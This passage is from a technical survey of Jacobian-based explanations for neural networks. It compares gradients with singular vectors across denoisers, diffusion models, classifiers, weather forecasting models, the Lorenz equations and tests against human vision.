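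Removing the biases did not reduce accuracy within the training range and greatly improved it outside that range. With pixel values from 0 to 255, a bias-free network trained on noise with a standard deviation σ of at most 10 still worked well at σ = 90. Mohan and colleagues got similar results with four architectures. They suggest that scaling suits photographs because a dimmed photograph is still a photograph, but don't claim to have fully explained the improvement.

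### Filters and kept patterns

A made-up image has four pixels with values 10, 12, 50 and 54, and an edge between the second and third. The denoiser averages the pair on each side of the edge, giving 11, 11, 52 and 52. The first row of the Jacobian is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) because the first denoised pixel is the average of the two noisy pixels on its side of the edge.

The SVD has two singular values of 1 and two of 0. The denoiser keeps the patterns (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which set the brightness of each side. It removes (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71), which are the differences within each side. You can't tell from any single row that only two patterns survive.

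In the bias-free networks, Mohan and colleagues found that each row is a filter adapted to the picture. The weights spread over smooth areas but stop at edges, and they spread further as the noise increases. Some weights are negative. Together they add up to one, although nothing in the architecture requires this. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) also examines rows and columns of DnCNN's Jacobian, with the network's biases left in. Its experiments suggest that a pixel's weight depends on its distance and on how similar its grey value is, much as in the bilateral filter, a classical method for smoothing without blurring edges.

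Mohan and colleagues computed the SVD of the Jacobian for ten natural images of 40 by 40 pixels with noise at σ = 50. Most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero. For the rest, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same, so the Jacobian was roughly symmetric and the network approximately projected the noisy image onto a small subspace. The singular vectors in this subspace looked like features of the clean image, while those with singular values near zero looked like unstructured noise.

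They measured the size of the subspace by its effective dimension,

d = Σᵢ σᵢ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values. This is the noise variance that gets through the network, divided by the variance of the noise in one pixel, and in the four-pixel example it is 2. They plotted d for each image and found that on average it fell roughly as 1/σ. The subspaces were also nested, with more than 95% of the subspace for a high noise level lying inside the one for a low level.

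This explains how the error grows with noise. If most of the network's error comes from noise it lets through, its squared error is about σ²d. With a fixed subspace, doubling σ would quadruple the squared error, but with d proportional to 1/σ, it only doubles. The measured performance matched this prediction.

Mohan and colleagues also report that the subspace contains almost all of the clean image, measured by squared length. Some of this overlap is expected, because average brightness makes up much of the squared length of a typical photograph, and a matrix whose rows sum to one leaves a uniform image unchanged.

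The two kept singular values in the four-pixel example are equal, so (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) are as valid a pair of singular vectors as the pair above. When singular values are equal or nearly equal, the subspace spanned by their singular vectors is more reliable than any one vector in it.

A matrix can have local rows and still have singular vectors that spread across the whole picture. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) discusses image data whose statistics are the same at every position. The best linear denoiser for such data applies one compact filter, the Wiener filter, at every position, so each row of its matrix is that filter shifted to a different place. This is a convolution, which multiplies each spatial frequency by a number. Apart from effects at the borders, its singular vectors are therefore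 waves that cover the whole picture.

### The bases of diffusion denoisers

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and denoising it step by step. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) studied bias-free denoisers of this kind through the eigenvectors of the Jacobian. They treated the Jacobian as symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which makes its eigenvectors and singular vectors the same.

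For the denoiser with the smallest possible squared error, symmetry is exact, because

J = Cov(x | y) / σ²

Here Cov(x | y) is the covariance of the clean image x given the noisy image y. Row i of the Jacobian therefore shows how the remaining uncertainty about pixel i is correlated with the uncertainty about every other pixel, and the singular vectors are the principal components of the uncertainty about the whole image. For a trained network, these interpretations hold only approximately.

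In a network trained on 100,000 face images, the eigenvectors oscillated along contours and across smooth areas, and those with smaller eigenvalues oscillated at higher frequencies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these eigenvectors a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The basis is unlikely to come from memorised faces, because two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

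Synthetic images of a disk were used to test whether the basis came from the data or from the network, because the best denoiser for them is known. The images varied in five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser should keep just five patterns, one for each kind of change. The network's top five eigenvectors closely matched these, but it also kept patterns that oscillated along the edge of the disk and across the background. As the noise fell, the network kept more of these extra patterns and its performance fell further below the optimum.

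This is strong evidence that the network itself favours such patterns, and it would be hard to get from the Jacobian's rows. The pictures were 80 by 80 pixels, so a user would have 6,400 filters to look at, and none of them would show that the network kept more than five patterns. The preference may not extend to other architectures. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for harmonic patterns in convolutional networks, but the diffusion transformer it examined did not appear to have them.

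*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) uses the spectrum to compare three transformer denoisers trained on ImageNet: a small one, a large one, and a large one with an additional training objective. It estimates the top ten eigenvalues on 100 images at each of 19 noise levels. Ranking the models by these eigenvalues gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of their generated images, while the denoising error did not clearly separate them.

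This is compatible with the result from Kadkhodaie and colleagues that the best possible error is σ² times the expected sum of all the eigenvalues. Their result implies that a good denoiser has many small eigenvalues, but the top ten can still grow while the rest shrink. Graikos and colleagues changed the training to strengthen the main responses or to suppress irrelevant ones. Either change improved the generated images, and using both improved them further. These experiments are stronger evidence for the link than a ranking of three models.

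### Enlarged and translated images, and classifiers

In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) study several kinds of network using the rows, columns and singular vectors of a matrix F. To obtain F, they freeze every non-linear unit in the state it has for one input, which turns the network into y = Fx + r, where r is a residual. In a ReLU network, F is the Jacobian and r is the net bias. They find the top singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying by F and its transpose, so they never need to store F.

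EDSR, a network that enlarges images by a factor of four, has more outputs than inputs, so its left singular vectors have more entries than its right ones. The right singular vectors were fine oscillations. The matching left singular vectors were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a nose, and were most compact at the largest singular values. A weaker network's left singular vectors showed less of the structure of a zebra's leg. The SVD thus indicated what each network could reconstruct, though the comparison used only a few pictures.

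Rows were more informative for CycleGAN, which translates photographs into other styles, such as Japanese prints. The row for one output pixel had weights near that pixel and on a distant patch of the photograph, which other output pixels also used. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues conclude that the network copies texture from one place to the rest of the picture. The singular vectors covered large areas with several objects, which is consistent with copying but doesn't show where the texture comes from.

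CycleGAN normalises its activations using their mean and standard deviation over the whole image. Freezing these values makes F a detached Jacobian, a matrix obtained by differentiating the network while its gates and normalisation factors stay fixed. Multiplying the input by F and adding r reproduces the output, but F doesn't capture how changing the input would change the normalisation. Later work on language models uses the same technique.

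For classifiers, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues examined one row of F at a time and did not use the SVD. The residual r supplied most of the class score. Its average share over 100 ImageNet images ranged from 78.5% for AlexNet to 95.0% for DenseNet-161, so gradient×input divides only the remaining 5% to 22% among the pixels. These shares depend on which pixel value counts as zero, because the input shift used by Kindermans and colleagues moves part of the score between Fx and r.

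They also projected each layer's biases back to the pixels and added them to gradient×input. The resulting maps for single classes looked random. But when each pixel "voted" for the class it contributed to most, the votes for the winning class clustered on the object. Comparing the rows revealed a pattern not visible in any single row, much as centring did for the Jacobian of the logits.

### What the Jacobian leaves out

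When b is not zero, a row times the input doesn't give the whole output, and neither does Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·y)uᵢ, the sum that rebuilds Jy from the singular vectors. The rows and singular vectors still correctly describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that a small eigenvalue marks a pattern that hardly affects the output, whether or not the network has biases.

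Sometimes a good denoiser needs a bias. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the best denoiser for Gaussian data with mean μ and covariance C as

f(y) = μ + J(y − μ), with J = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, so that b = (I − J)μ. Take a single pixel with mean 100 and the same variance as the noise. Then J is 0.5, and a noisy value of 120 becomes 110. The Jacobian times the input accounts for 60 of this and the bias for 50.

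In a denoiser, b is a picture that a user can look at, and Wang and colleagues show it separately from the rows and columns. In a classifier it is one number per class, which says nothing about where in the image that part of the score came from. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, therefore assign it to the neurons whose biases produced it. If x and all the biases in a ReLU network double, so does every layer's output. The argument that gave f(y) = Jy then gives

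f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

where bₖ is the bias of neuron k. The first sum is gradient×input, and each term of the second is the contribution of one neuron's bias. The biases have to include constants from batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the explicit ones.

They also argue that no map with one number per input can both stay the same throughout a linear region and, together with the input, determine the output. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, so the map would have to represent D + 1 numbers with only D. Strictly, this rules out only maps that vary continuously with the weights and the bias, but a map that packed two numbers into one pixel would be unreadable.

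Integrated gradients produces attributions that sum to the change in output from the baseline, but they can rank the inputs differently within a region where the function is linear. In the paper's example, f is x₁ + 3x₂ when neither input exceeds 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The order of importance reverses even though the same linear function applies at both points.

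Full gradients avoid this reversal but may not give the answer the user wanted. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full gradients attribute the whole output to the outer bias, while integrated gradients attributes it to the input. Only integrated gradients shows what changed between the baseline and x.

For display, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the bias terms of the convolutional layers into images, take absolute values, rescale them and add them to the gradient×input map. The resulting map, FullGrad, no longer sums to the output and leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. They support FullGrad with deletion tests.

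The alternative is to design the network so that b is zero. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) does this with a recent convolutional design. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) wraps any network, including a transformer, so that f(y) = Jy and every row of J sums to one. The wrapped transformer was trained only at σ = 25, but its filters stayed aligned with edges at σ = 5, while the unwrapped transformer's filters spread out and blurred the picture.

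### Contours and copied regions

Recent studies combine singular vectors or eigenvectors of the Jacobian with its individual rows or columns to show both what a denoiser does to a picture and where or how it does so. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, gave a diffusion denoiser a picture of scattered line segments, some of which lined up to form two hidden contours. The top eigenvectors of the denoiser's Jacobian joined the aligned segments into continuous lines.

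To see how this could happen, they trained a small model with one layer of interacting units, whose Jacobian they could factorise into the units' image features and an inner factor describing their interactions. Each column of the inner factor shows how a disturbance to one unit spreads. It spreads only through active units, and training had strengthened the connections between units that respond to aligned segments. The columns thus give a mechanism for completing contours in the small model, but the large denoiser may use a different one.

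Diffusion models sometimes copy part of a training image into an otherwise new picture. Jaziri and colleagues earlier used the largest singular value of the Jacobian to study the copying of whole images, but a single number can't show which region the model copied. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of each row instead. In a copied region, the rows are close to zero because the denoiser returns stored values regardless of the noisy input. Each row should sum to about one in a newly generated region.

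If the model in the four-pixel example has memorised the right half and always returns 50 there, the row sums change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0), which identifies the memorised half. The singular values change from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 0. When a denoiser averages a uniform region of any size, it keeps only one pattern there, so memorising the region would remove only that pattern. An earlier method by Kim and Lee used the diagonal of the Jacobian, which has a similar weakness because averaging over N pixels gives diagonal entries of 1/N, and these are hard to tell from zero when N is large.

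Mahajan and colleagues combined the row sums with a test for whether an image contains any copied content. This located copied regions better than the earlier methods in seven of ten settings. On a diffusion transformer that works without text prompts, the average overlap with the true regions rose from 0.666 to 0.869, where 1 is perfect.

The row-sum test would not apply directly to the bias-free networks of Mohan and colleagues. If f(y) = Jy, a row of zeros in J produces an output of zero. A bias-free network that reproduces a stored bright pixel must therefore have a non-zero row for that pixel, and that row may well sum to one.

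## Faithfulness tests: deleted pixels, Lorenz equations, weather forecasts and human vision

Gradients and singular vectors each do best on a test that matches their own definition. Among all input steps of the same small length, a step along ∇f_c changes output c the most, and a step along v₁ changes the whole set of outputs the most. In the earlier example with f₁ = 3x₁, f₂ = 3x₁ and f₃ = 4x₂, a step of 0.1 along the gradient of f₃ changes that logit by 0.4, while a step along v₁ doesn't change it. Measured over all three logits together, the change is 0.42 for the step along v₁ and 0.40 for the step along the gradient.

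Running such a test on a real network would add little, because the Jacobian already determines the result. A step along v₁ changes output c by |cos(∇f_c, v₁)| times as much as a step along the gradient does. The gradient's step achieves at least that fraction of v₁'s effect on the outputs as a whole, but this is true of any matrix and doesn't make the gradient a better explanation. A more informative test needs a standard that doesn't come from the Jacobian.

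### Deleting pixels

The most common tests of attribution methods delete parts of the input. A researcher ranks the pixels by an attribution map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with black, and measures how much the class score changes. In Srinivas and Fleuret's test on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, deleting the pixels ranked highest by several saliency methods changed the score about as much as deleting random pixels. Scattered black pixels create sharp edges, which disrupt the network's output whether or not the deleted pixels mattered.

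They therefore deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should change the score less when the map is better. The score changed less with FullGrad, their own method, than with the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2018 as another way to deal with the artefacts. It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new classifier on the result. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels held information the rest of the image lacked. Srinivas and Fleuret ran this test on CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer network and averaged three runs. FullGrad again came first, ahead of the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and a squared version of SmoothGrad. But the maps explain the original network, and the retrained one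 can learn from parts of the image that the original ignored. It can even infer the class from the positions of the missing pixels.

FullGrad did much worse on a third test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that count for 8 and against 3. This test depends on the signs of the pixels' contributions, which FullGrad normally discards by taking absolute values. A version that kept the signs did much better on the digits but worse on the other two tests. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the purpose, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose how to process a map according to the test that matters for their application.

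Deletion is a poor test of singular vectors and not a much better test of plain gradients. Suppose an output is 10(x₁ − x₂) and both pixels have the value 1. The gradient and v₁ both point along (0.71, −0.71). Raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes the output by 2, as the gradient predicts, but blacking out both pixels leaves the output at zero. Deletion always takes a large step toward black, whatever the signs in the gradient or v₁. The mismatch is worse for patterns that cover the whole picture, such as the wave-shaped singular vectors of a Wiener filter. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their entries in such a vector selects the crests and troughs, and blacking those out adds stripes to the picture instead of removing the wave.

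One could delete the pattern itself by replacing x with x − (vᵢ·x)vᵢ. Within one linear region, this changes the outputs by a vector of length σᵢ|vᵢ·x|. In the two-pixel example, vᵢ·x is zero for the leading pattern, so deleting it has no effect even though the network is very sensitive to it. This test would measure how much of the current output comes from each pattern, which is an attribution. It could rank the terms σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ of a bias-free denoiser, since they add up to the output, but it couldn't show how well a singular vector describes sensitivity.

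### A network that learned the Lorenz equations

For some systems, researchers know the equations behind the data and can compare an explanation with those. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, did this with the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that has been a standard example of chaos since 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

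dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state moves around two lobes shaped like butterfly wings. On a lobe, small changes to the starting state mostly stay small. Near the centre, a small change in x or y can send the state to the other lobe.

Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They computed the Jacobian of the true forecast from the equations, using a tangent-linear model, which follows a small disturbance along the system's path. The network's Jacobian and the true one are both 3×3 matrices, so each of the network's gradients can be compared with the true gradient.

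Attributions have no counterpart in physics, so Higgs and colleagues built references by putting the true Jacobian into the attribution formulas. They multiplied its columns by the state to get a reference for gradient×input and LRP, and averaged it along a path from a baseline to get one for integrated gradients and Shapley values. They then compared seven methods with the three references at 500 points.

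The methods fell into three families: the gradient, attributions without an explicit baseline, and attributions with one. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, leaving aside one LRP rule, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference from another family. Signs agreed with the matching reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with another in 65% to 76%. Each family did best against the reference that shares its formula, which partly repeats the difficulty described at the start of this section. Still, the results show that sensitivity and attribution aren't interchangeable, even when the network forecasts almost perfectly.

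The exception was the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which keeps only positive contributions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient×input, compared with 0.95 for two LRP rules that keep negative contributions. Higgs and colleagues used the positive-only rule in just one layer, so even a single such layer can distort an attribution.

#### Good forecasts with wrong gradients

Gradient saliency computes the network's own gradient exactly, apart from rounding error, so any other difference from the true gradient comes from the network. Higgs and colleagues found that the two gradients differed most in direction where the network's forecasts were most accurate.

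Higgs and colleagues measured the angle between each explanation's 3×3 matrix and its matching reference, and compared it with σ_max/σ_min, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the true Jacobian. For six of the seven methods, the angle fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error had a weak positive rank correlation with the ratio, at 0.23. They explain that errors hardly grow on the stable lobes, so a network with the wrong sensitivities can still forecast well there. Near the centre, even a network with the right sensitivities makes larger errors, because the system amplifies them.

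Part of the trend may come from how it was measured. The Lorenz equations shrink every small volume of states by the same factor, to about 3.3% of its size over 0.25 time units. This fixes the product of the three singular values, so a very large ratio requires a large σ₁. One pattern then dominates the true Jacobian, and the angle mostly reflects whether the network has learned that pattern. An error of a given absolute size also produces a smaller angle when the true Jacobian is large. Comparing the singular vectors one at a time, along with the absolute errors, would show how much of the trend remains.

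#### Adding up the outputs

Higgs and colleagues summed the absolute values of the three gradients to show one importance per input. They warn that the sum hides the sign of an effect and which output it acts on. In the Shapley maps, for instance, most of y's importance came from its effect on the predicted z.

The sum also doesn't show how the outputs respond to combinations of inputs. For example, a Jacobian with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and one with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give each input an importance of 2. The first has singular values of 2 and 0, and raising one input while lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on the outputs. The second has two singular values of about 1.41, so input changes of the same size have equally large effects in every direction.

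A common shortcut is to combine the outputs into one number before differentiating, which takes a single backward pass but can miss structure in the separate gradients. For larger forecasting models, Higgs and colleagues recommend work on diagnostics that keep several outputs separate, such as the leading singular vectors of the learned Jacobian.

### Gradients and singular vectors in weather forecasting

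Weather forecasters were comparing the two kinds of explanation long before neural networks could forecast the weather. Let M be the Jacobian of a forecast with respect to the initial state of the atmosphere. A forecaster who wants to know what controls one quantity R, such as the wind energy over a region, computes

∇R = Mᵀr

where r is the gradient of R with respect to the forecast state. This is adjoint sensitivity. An adjoint model obtains it in a single run backward in time, and *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) notes that backpropagation through a neural network is the equivalent calculation. If R is one output of the forecast, ∇R is one row of M.

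Singular vectors are the initial disturbances that grow most over a set period, and they don't depend on a choice of R. Forecasters have used them since the 1990s to start ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different initial states. M is far too large to store, so forecasters usually compute the vectors by alternating between tangent-linear and adjoint runs.

#### Choosing the norm

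The atmosphere's variables have different units, so forecasters have to choose how to measure the size of a disturbance. They look for the δ that maximises

(δᵀMᵀEMδ) / (δᵀCδ)

where the matrix C measures the disturbance at the start and E measures it at the end. The plain SVD sets both to the identity matrix.

Palmer et al. (1998), in *Singular Vectors, Metrics, and Adaptive Observations*, argued that the purpose of the calculation in principle determines the norm. They wanted to find where extra observations would be most useful. For studies of predictability, the norm has to reflect the observing network and the way forecasters combine observations into an initial state. They found that energy is a reasonable first approximation to the right norm for such studies, but not for studying the dynamics of the atmosphere alone.

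If C is the inverse of P, the covariance matrix of the errors in the initial state, a disturbance counts as small when it is a likely error and large when it is an unlikely one. The leading singular vector is then the plausible error that changes the forecast most. Changing the units also changes P, so the choice of units no longer affects which pattern comes first. In the three-output example, if the typical error is 1 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂, these errors change the output by 4.24 and 2 respectively, so x₁ comes first in any units.

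This works because forecasters can estimate the error in their initial state. The input error is also known for a denoiser, and the Euclidean norm is the right one because white noise is equally strong in every pixel. The right choice of P is much less obvious for a classifier given a clear photograph.

The choice of norm also matters for adjoint sensitivity when someone uses it to pick a disturbance. The smallest disturbance that produces a given change in R points along C⁻¹∇R, where C is the matrix that defines the norm. This direction matches the gradient only for some choices of C.

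#### Fewer than 30 patterns

Gelaro et al. (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Forecast Errors and the Construction of Optimal Perturbations*, compared the two directly at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their quantity R was the error of a forecast after 48 hours. If e is the error and the norms are plain, the gradient of ½‖e‖² is

Mᵀe = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·e)vᵢ

This is the same identity that expresses the gradient of one output through singular vectors, with the forecast error in place of the output.

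In general, fewer than 30 singular vectors captured a large fraction of the variance of the adjoint sensitivity pattern over the Northern Hemisphere, especially when the forecast was poor. Some of this agreement is built in, because the factor σᵢ gives fast-growing patterns more weight. But if the error had been nearly perpendicular to the leading uᵢ, 30 vectors would not have been enough. The closer match for poor forecasts suggests that those forecasts failed along the unstable directions given by the singular vectors.

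Gelaro et al. also computed a pseudo-inverse perturbation, the smallest initial change that would account for the error within the chosen patterns. It divides each pattern's contribution to the error by σᵢ, which gives the size of the correction that pattern needs. The gradient multiplies by σᵢ instead, so it is largest where a small change would have had the most effect. The two can therefore rank patterns in opposite orders. If two patterns with singular values of 10 and 2 each contribute an error of 1, their weights are 10 and 2 in the gradient but 0.1 and 0.5 in the pseudo-inverse.

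Gelaro et al. then added these perturbations to the initial states and ran the forecasts again. The new forecasts were significantly better in the medium range, well beyond the first 48 hours. An improvement at 48 hours would have been partly circular, because they derived the correction from the error at that time. The later improvement is evidence that the patterns describe how errors grow in the atmosphere. ECMWF's *IFS documentation CY25R1* cites a similar result by Rabier and colleagues from 1996 as one reason for basing its ensembles on singular vectors.

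Gelaro et al. built both kinds of perturbation from singular vectors, so these experiments don't compare gradients with singular vectors. They do show that the gradient of an error, which nobody can compute until the weather has happened, lies mostly in a space that forecasters can compute in advance. Forecasters have to recalculate the singular vectors for each state, because those from one stretch of a forecast, followed to its end, had almost nothing in common with the new ones for the next stretch.

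In one case, Palmer et al. compared the regions highlighted by singular vectors with those that experts had marked as sensitive using potential vorticity, a measure of rotation and layering that air carries with it. The two sets of regions only partly overlapped. Palmer et al. explain that the experts' method emphasises the transport of air, while singular vectors emphasise the propagation of waves. An explanation can therefore be correct for a weather model and still differ from an expert's judgement.

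### Learned weather and climate models

A neural network's gradient is immediately available, but it may not match the physics. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid heated from below, which the Lorenz equations drastically simplify. The team trained four networks on data from a numerical simulation and compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of that simulation. The forecast quantity was the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead.

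| Network | Rank by forecast error | Mean relative error of the gradient | Mean cosine with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | near 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | near 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | near 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But the gradients of three of them had a relative error above 1 on average, which is worse than a map of zeros would get. The true gradient formed a continuous band upstream of the region, along the path of the warm fluid that later arrives there. The Swin Transformer's gradient had scattered patches of both signs instead.

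Chen and colleagues also applied small but finite disturbances to the initial state. Each network's gradient predicted that network's response well, but the networks responded differently from the simulation. The gradients were therefore faithful to the networks but not to the fluid. An explanation method can't correct this mismatch, and the singular vectors of the same Jacobians would be equally faithful to the networks.

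Two studies reviewed by Higgs and colleagues give mixed results for full-scale weather models. In a 2025 study of cyclone Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues, a neural network's gradient and a conventional adjoint identified the same narrow band of moisture as the storm's main driver. But in a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues, GraphCast, a learned global weather model, kept a false sensitivity at the location of the disturbance, lacked the expected pattern upstream, and overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold. The gradients of NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with conventional equations, were noisy from one atmospheric level to the next. In both studies, the learned and conventional models differ in more than their gradients, so Chen and colleagues used a matched simulation.

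The review also covers work by Vonich and Hakim, who used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its initial states and cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86%. This resembles the experiment by Gelaro et al., but a large gain doesn't by itself show that the gradients are physical, because an adjusted initial state can also compensate for faults in the network.

Without a physical adjoint, researchers have to use weaker checks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) extracts gradients from climate models that generate states out of noise, and compares them with the effect of small changes to the inputs. This can reveal mistakes in calculating a gradient, but not whether the network has learned the wrong physics. For a network that predicts El Niño, Chen and colleagues also looked for consistency across events and agreement with known precursors. Such agreement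 is useful evidence, but testing for it would count against a network that had found a new precursor.

#### Singular vectors without an adjoint

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, computed approximate singular vectors for Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei that forecasts 24 hours ahead. Their method uses only ordinary forecasts. It adds random noise v to the initial state x with a small amplitude h, runs the model f, and takes the difference

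f(x + hv) − f(x)

The part of this difference that is perpendicular to the earlier disturbances becomes the next disturbance. After m rounds, the method has a small m-by-m matrix that describes how these disturbances turn into one another. It takes the SVD of that matrix and converts the result back into weather patterns.

Winkler and Denhard report that random noise turned into dynamically meaningful patterns, which grew from the start of the forecast. They also cite a 2022 study by Selz and colleagues in which adding singular vectors to the initial uncertainty shortened the period of useful prediction by about a day. Those disturbances revealed growth that did not appear in the same experiment without them.

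Unlike an exact SVD of the Jacobian, the method uses finite differences and never applies the Jacobian's transpose. Finite differences include some non-linear effects, which may help a forecaster who cares about errors of realistic size. Without the transpose, feeding forecasts back in favours patterns that keep growing over repeated periods, and these needn't be the patterns that grow most in one period. With few rounds, the result may therefore miss part of the true v₁. Pangu-Weather is differentiable, so comparing the result with singular vectors computed by backpropagation could show how much is missed.

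### Distortions that people can and cannot see

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used singular vectors to test networks as models of human vision. They treated the outputs of a network layer as the brain's responses to a picture and added noise of equal strength to each response. The Fisher information is then JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the layer, and its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J. (The probability-weighted Fisher matrix of a classifier follows from the same definition when the random response is a class label.)

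The weakest pattern vᵢ that an ideal observer can detect from these noisy responses has a strength proportional to 1/σᵢ. So v₁ should be the easiest distortion for people to see and the last singular vector the hardest. Berardino and colleagues call these two patterns eigen-distortions.

They computed both for six photographs. In each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials with distortions of varying strength, the detection threshold was the strength at which the observer would choose correctly 75% of the time. The score of a model was the average of

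log(threshold for the least noticeable / threshold for the most noticeable)

If people need ten times as much of one pattern as of the other, the score is 2.3. Two equally visible patterns give a score of zero.

In a test with ten observers, the early layers of VGG16 predicted human thresholds better than the deep layers did. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see for deeper layers, as they should be for a better model, but the distortions predicted to be least noticeable generally became easier to see too, possibly because the deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the picture has pixels. Some changes to the picture therefore have a singular value of zero, and people may well notice them even though the layer doesn't respond to them.

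A second experiment with 19 observers compared models that Berardino and colleagues had trained on human ratings of distorted pictures. One was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and another was a weighted version of VGG16. A third had 12 parameters and simulated the lateral geniculate nucleus, an early stage of the visual system, including its gain control, which scales a response by the activity around it. The three models had similar correlations with new ratings from the same database, at 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82.

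The eigen-distortions separated the models clearly. Berardino and colleagues plot the thresholds on a logarithmic scale and rank the models by average score. The 12-parameter model and its two simpler versions with gain control came first, followed by the early layers of the original VGG16, then the convolutional network and the weighted VGG16. The test used only six photographs, but it revealed failures that the ratings had not, because it targeted the pictures on which each model was most likely to be wrong.

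The human vision test evaluates the networks as models of vision, not singular vectors as explanations. The first singular vector of a deep VGG16 layer is the pattern that changes that layer's output most. If people can't see the pattern, VGG16 differs from human vision, but the explanation of VGG16 is still correct. Similarly, a saliency map that looks natural to people isn't necessarily a correct explanation of the network.

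The experiment needs the whole Jacobian because the gradient of a single unit would predict that one pattern is visible and that every change perpendicular to it is invisible, so it couldn't pick out a least noticeable distortion. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) also uses Fisher matrices and compares the sensitivities of several image models around the same picture.

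### Tests that could compare the two fairly

Gradients and singular vectors both come from the Jacobian J, so comparing them requires a separate task on which to score them. One possible test is to fix k patterns from each method before choosing a set of output weights w. The gradient of the weighted sum of outputs is then Jᵀw, and each method's score is the share of the squared length of Jᵀw that its k patterns can reproduce.

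If w is always output c, the gradient of c gets a perfect score with a single pattern. If w is random and favours no direction, nothing does better on average than the first k singular vectors, which capture

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

of the expected squared length. In the three-output example with k = 1, v₁ captures 18/34, or 53%, and the gradient of f₃ captures 47%. The gradient of f₁ also captures 53%, because it lies along v₁.

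The informative cases are those where the experimenter does not choose w. In the study by Gelaro et al., the weather determined w, and a few dozen singular vectors did well. For an image classifier, w could be the difference between two classes that users confuse, such as "cat" and "lynx". A few gradients might then do better than the same number of singular vectors, since users ask about a few classes far more often than about the rest.

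A second test would take steps of equal, finite length along the gradient and along v₁ and compare the network's response with the linear prediction. Both predictions become exact as the steps shrink, so the test would show along which direction the prediction stays accurate for larger steps. It should record all the outputs, because measuring output c alone would leave most of the prediction for v₁ untested.

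The Lorenz and convection studies suggest a third test, in which the true Jacobian is available. A researcher could compare the network's gradients with the true gradients, and the space spanned by its leading singular vectors with the corresponding space for the true Jacobian. Either the gradients or the singular vectors could prove more accurate. Each singular vector is a weighted sum of all the gradients, so independent errors in the gradients partly cancel in v₁. But when σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, v₁ becomes unstable, while the individual gradients are unaffected.

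## Language models rewritten as one matrix per input token

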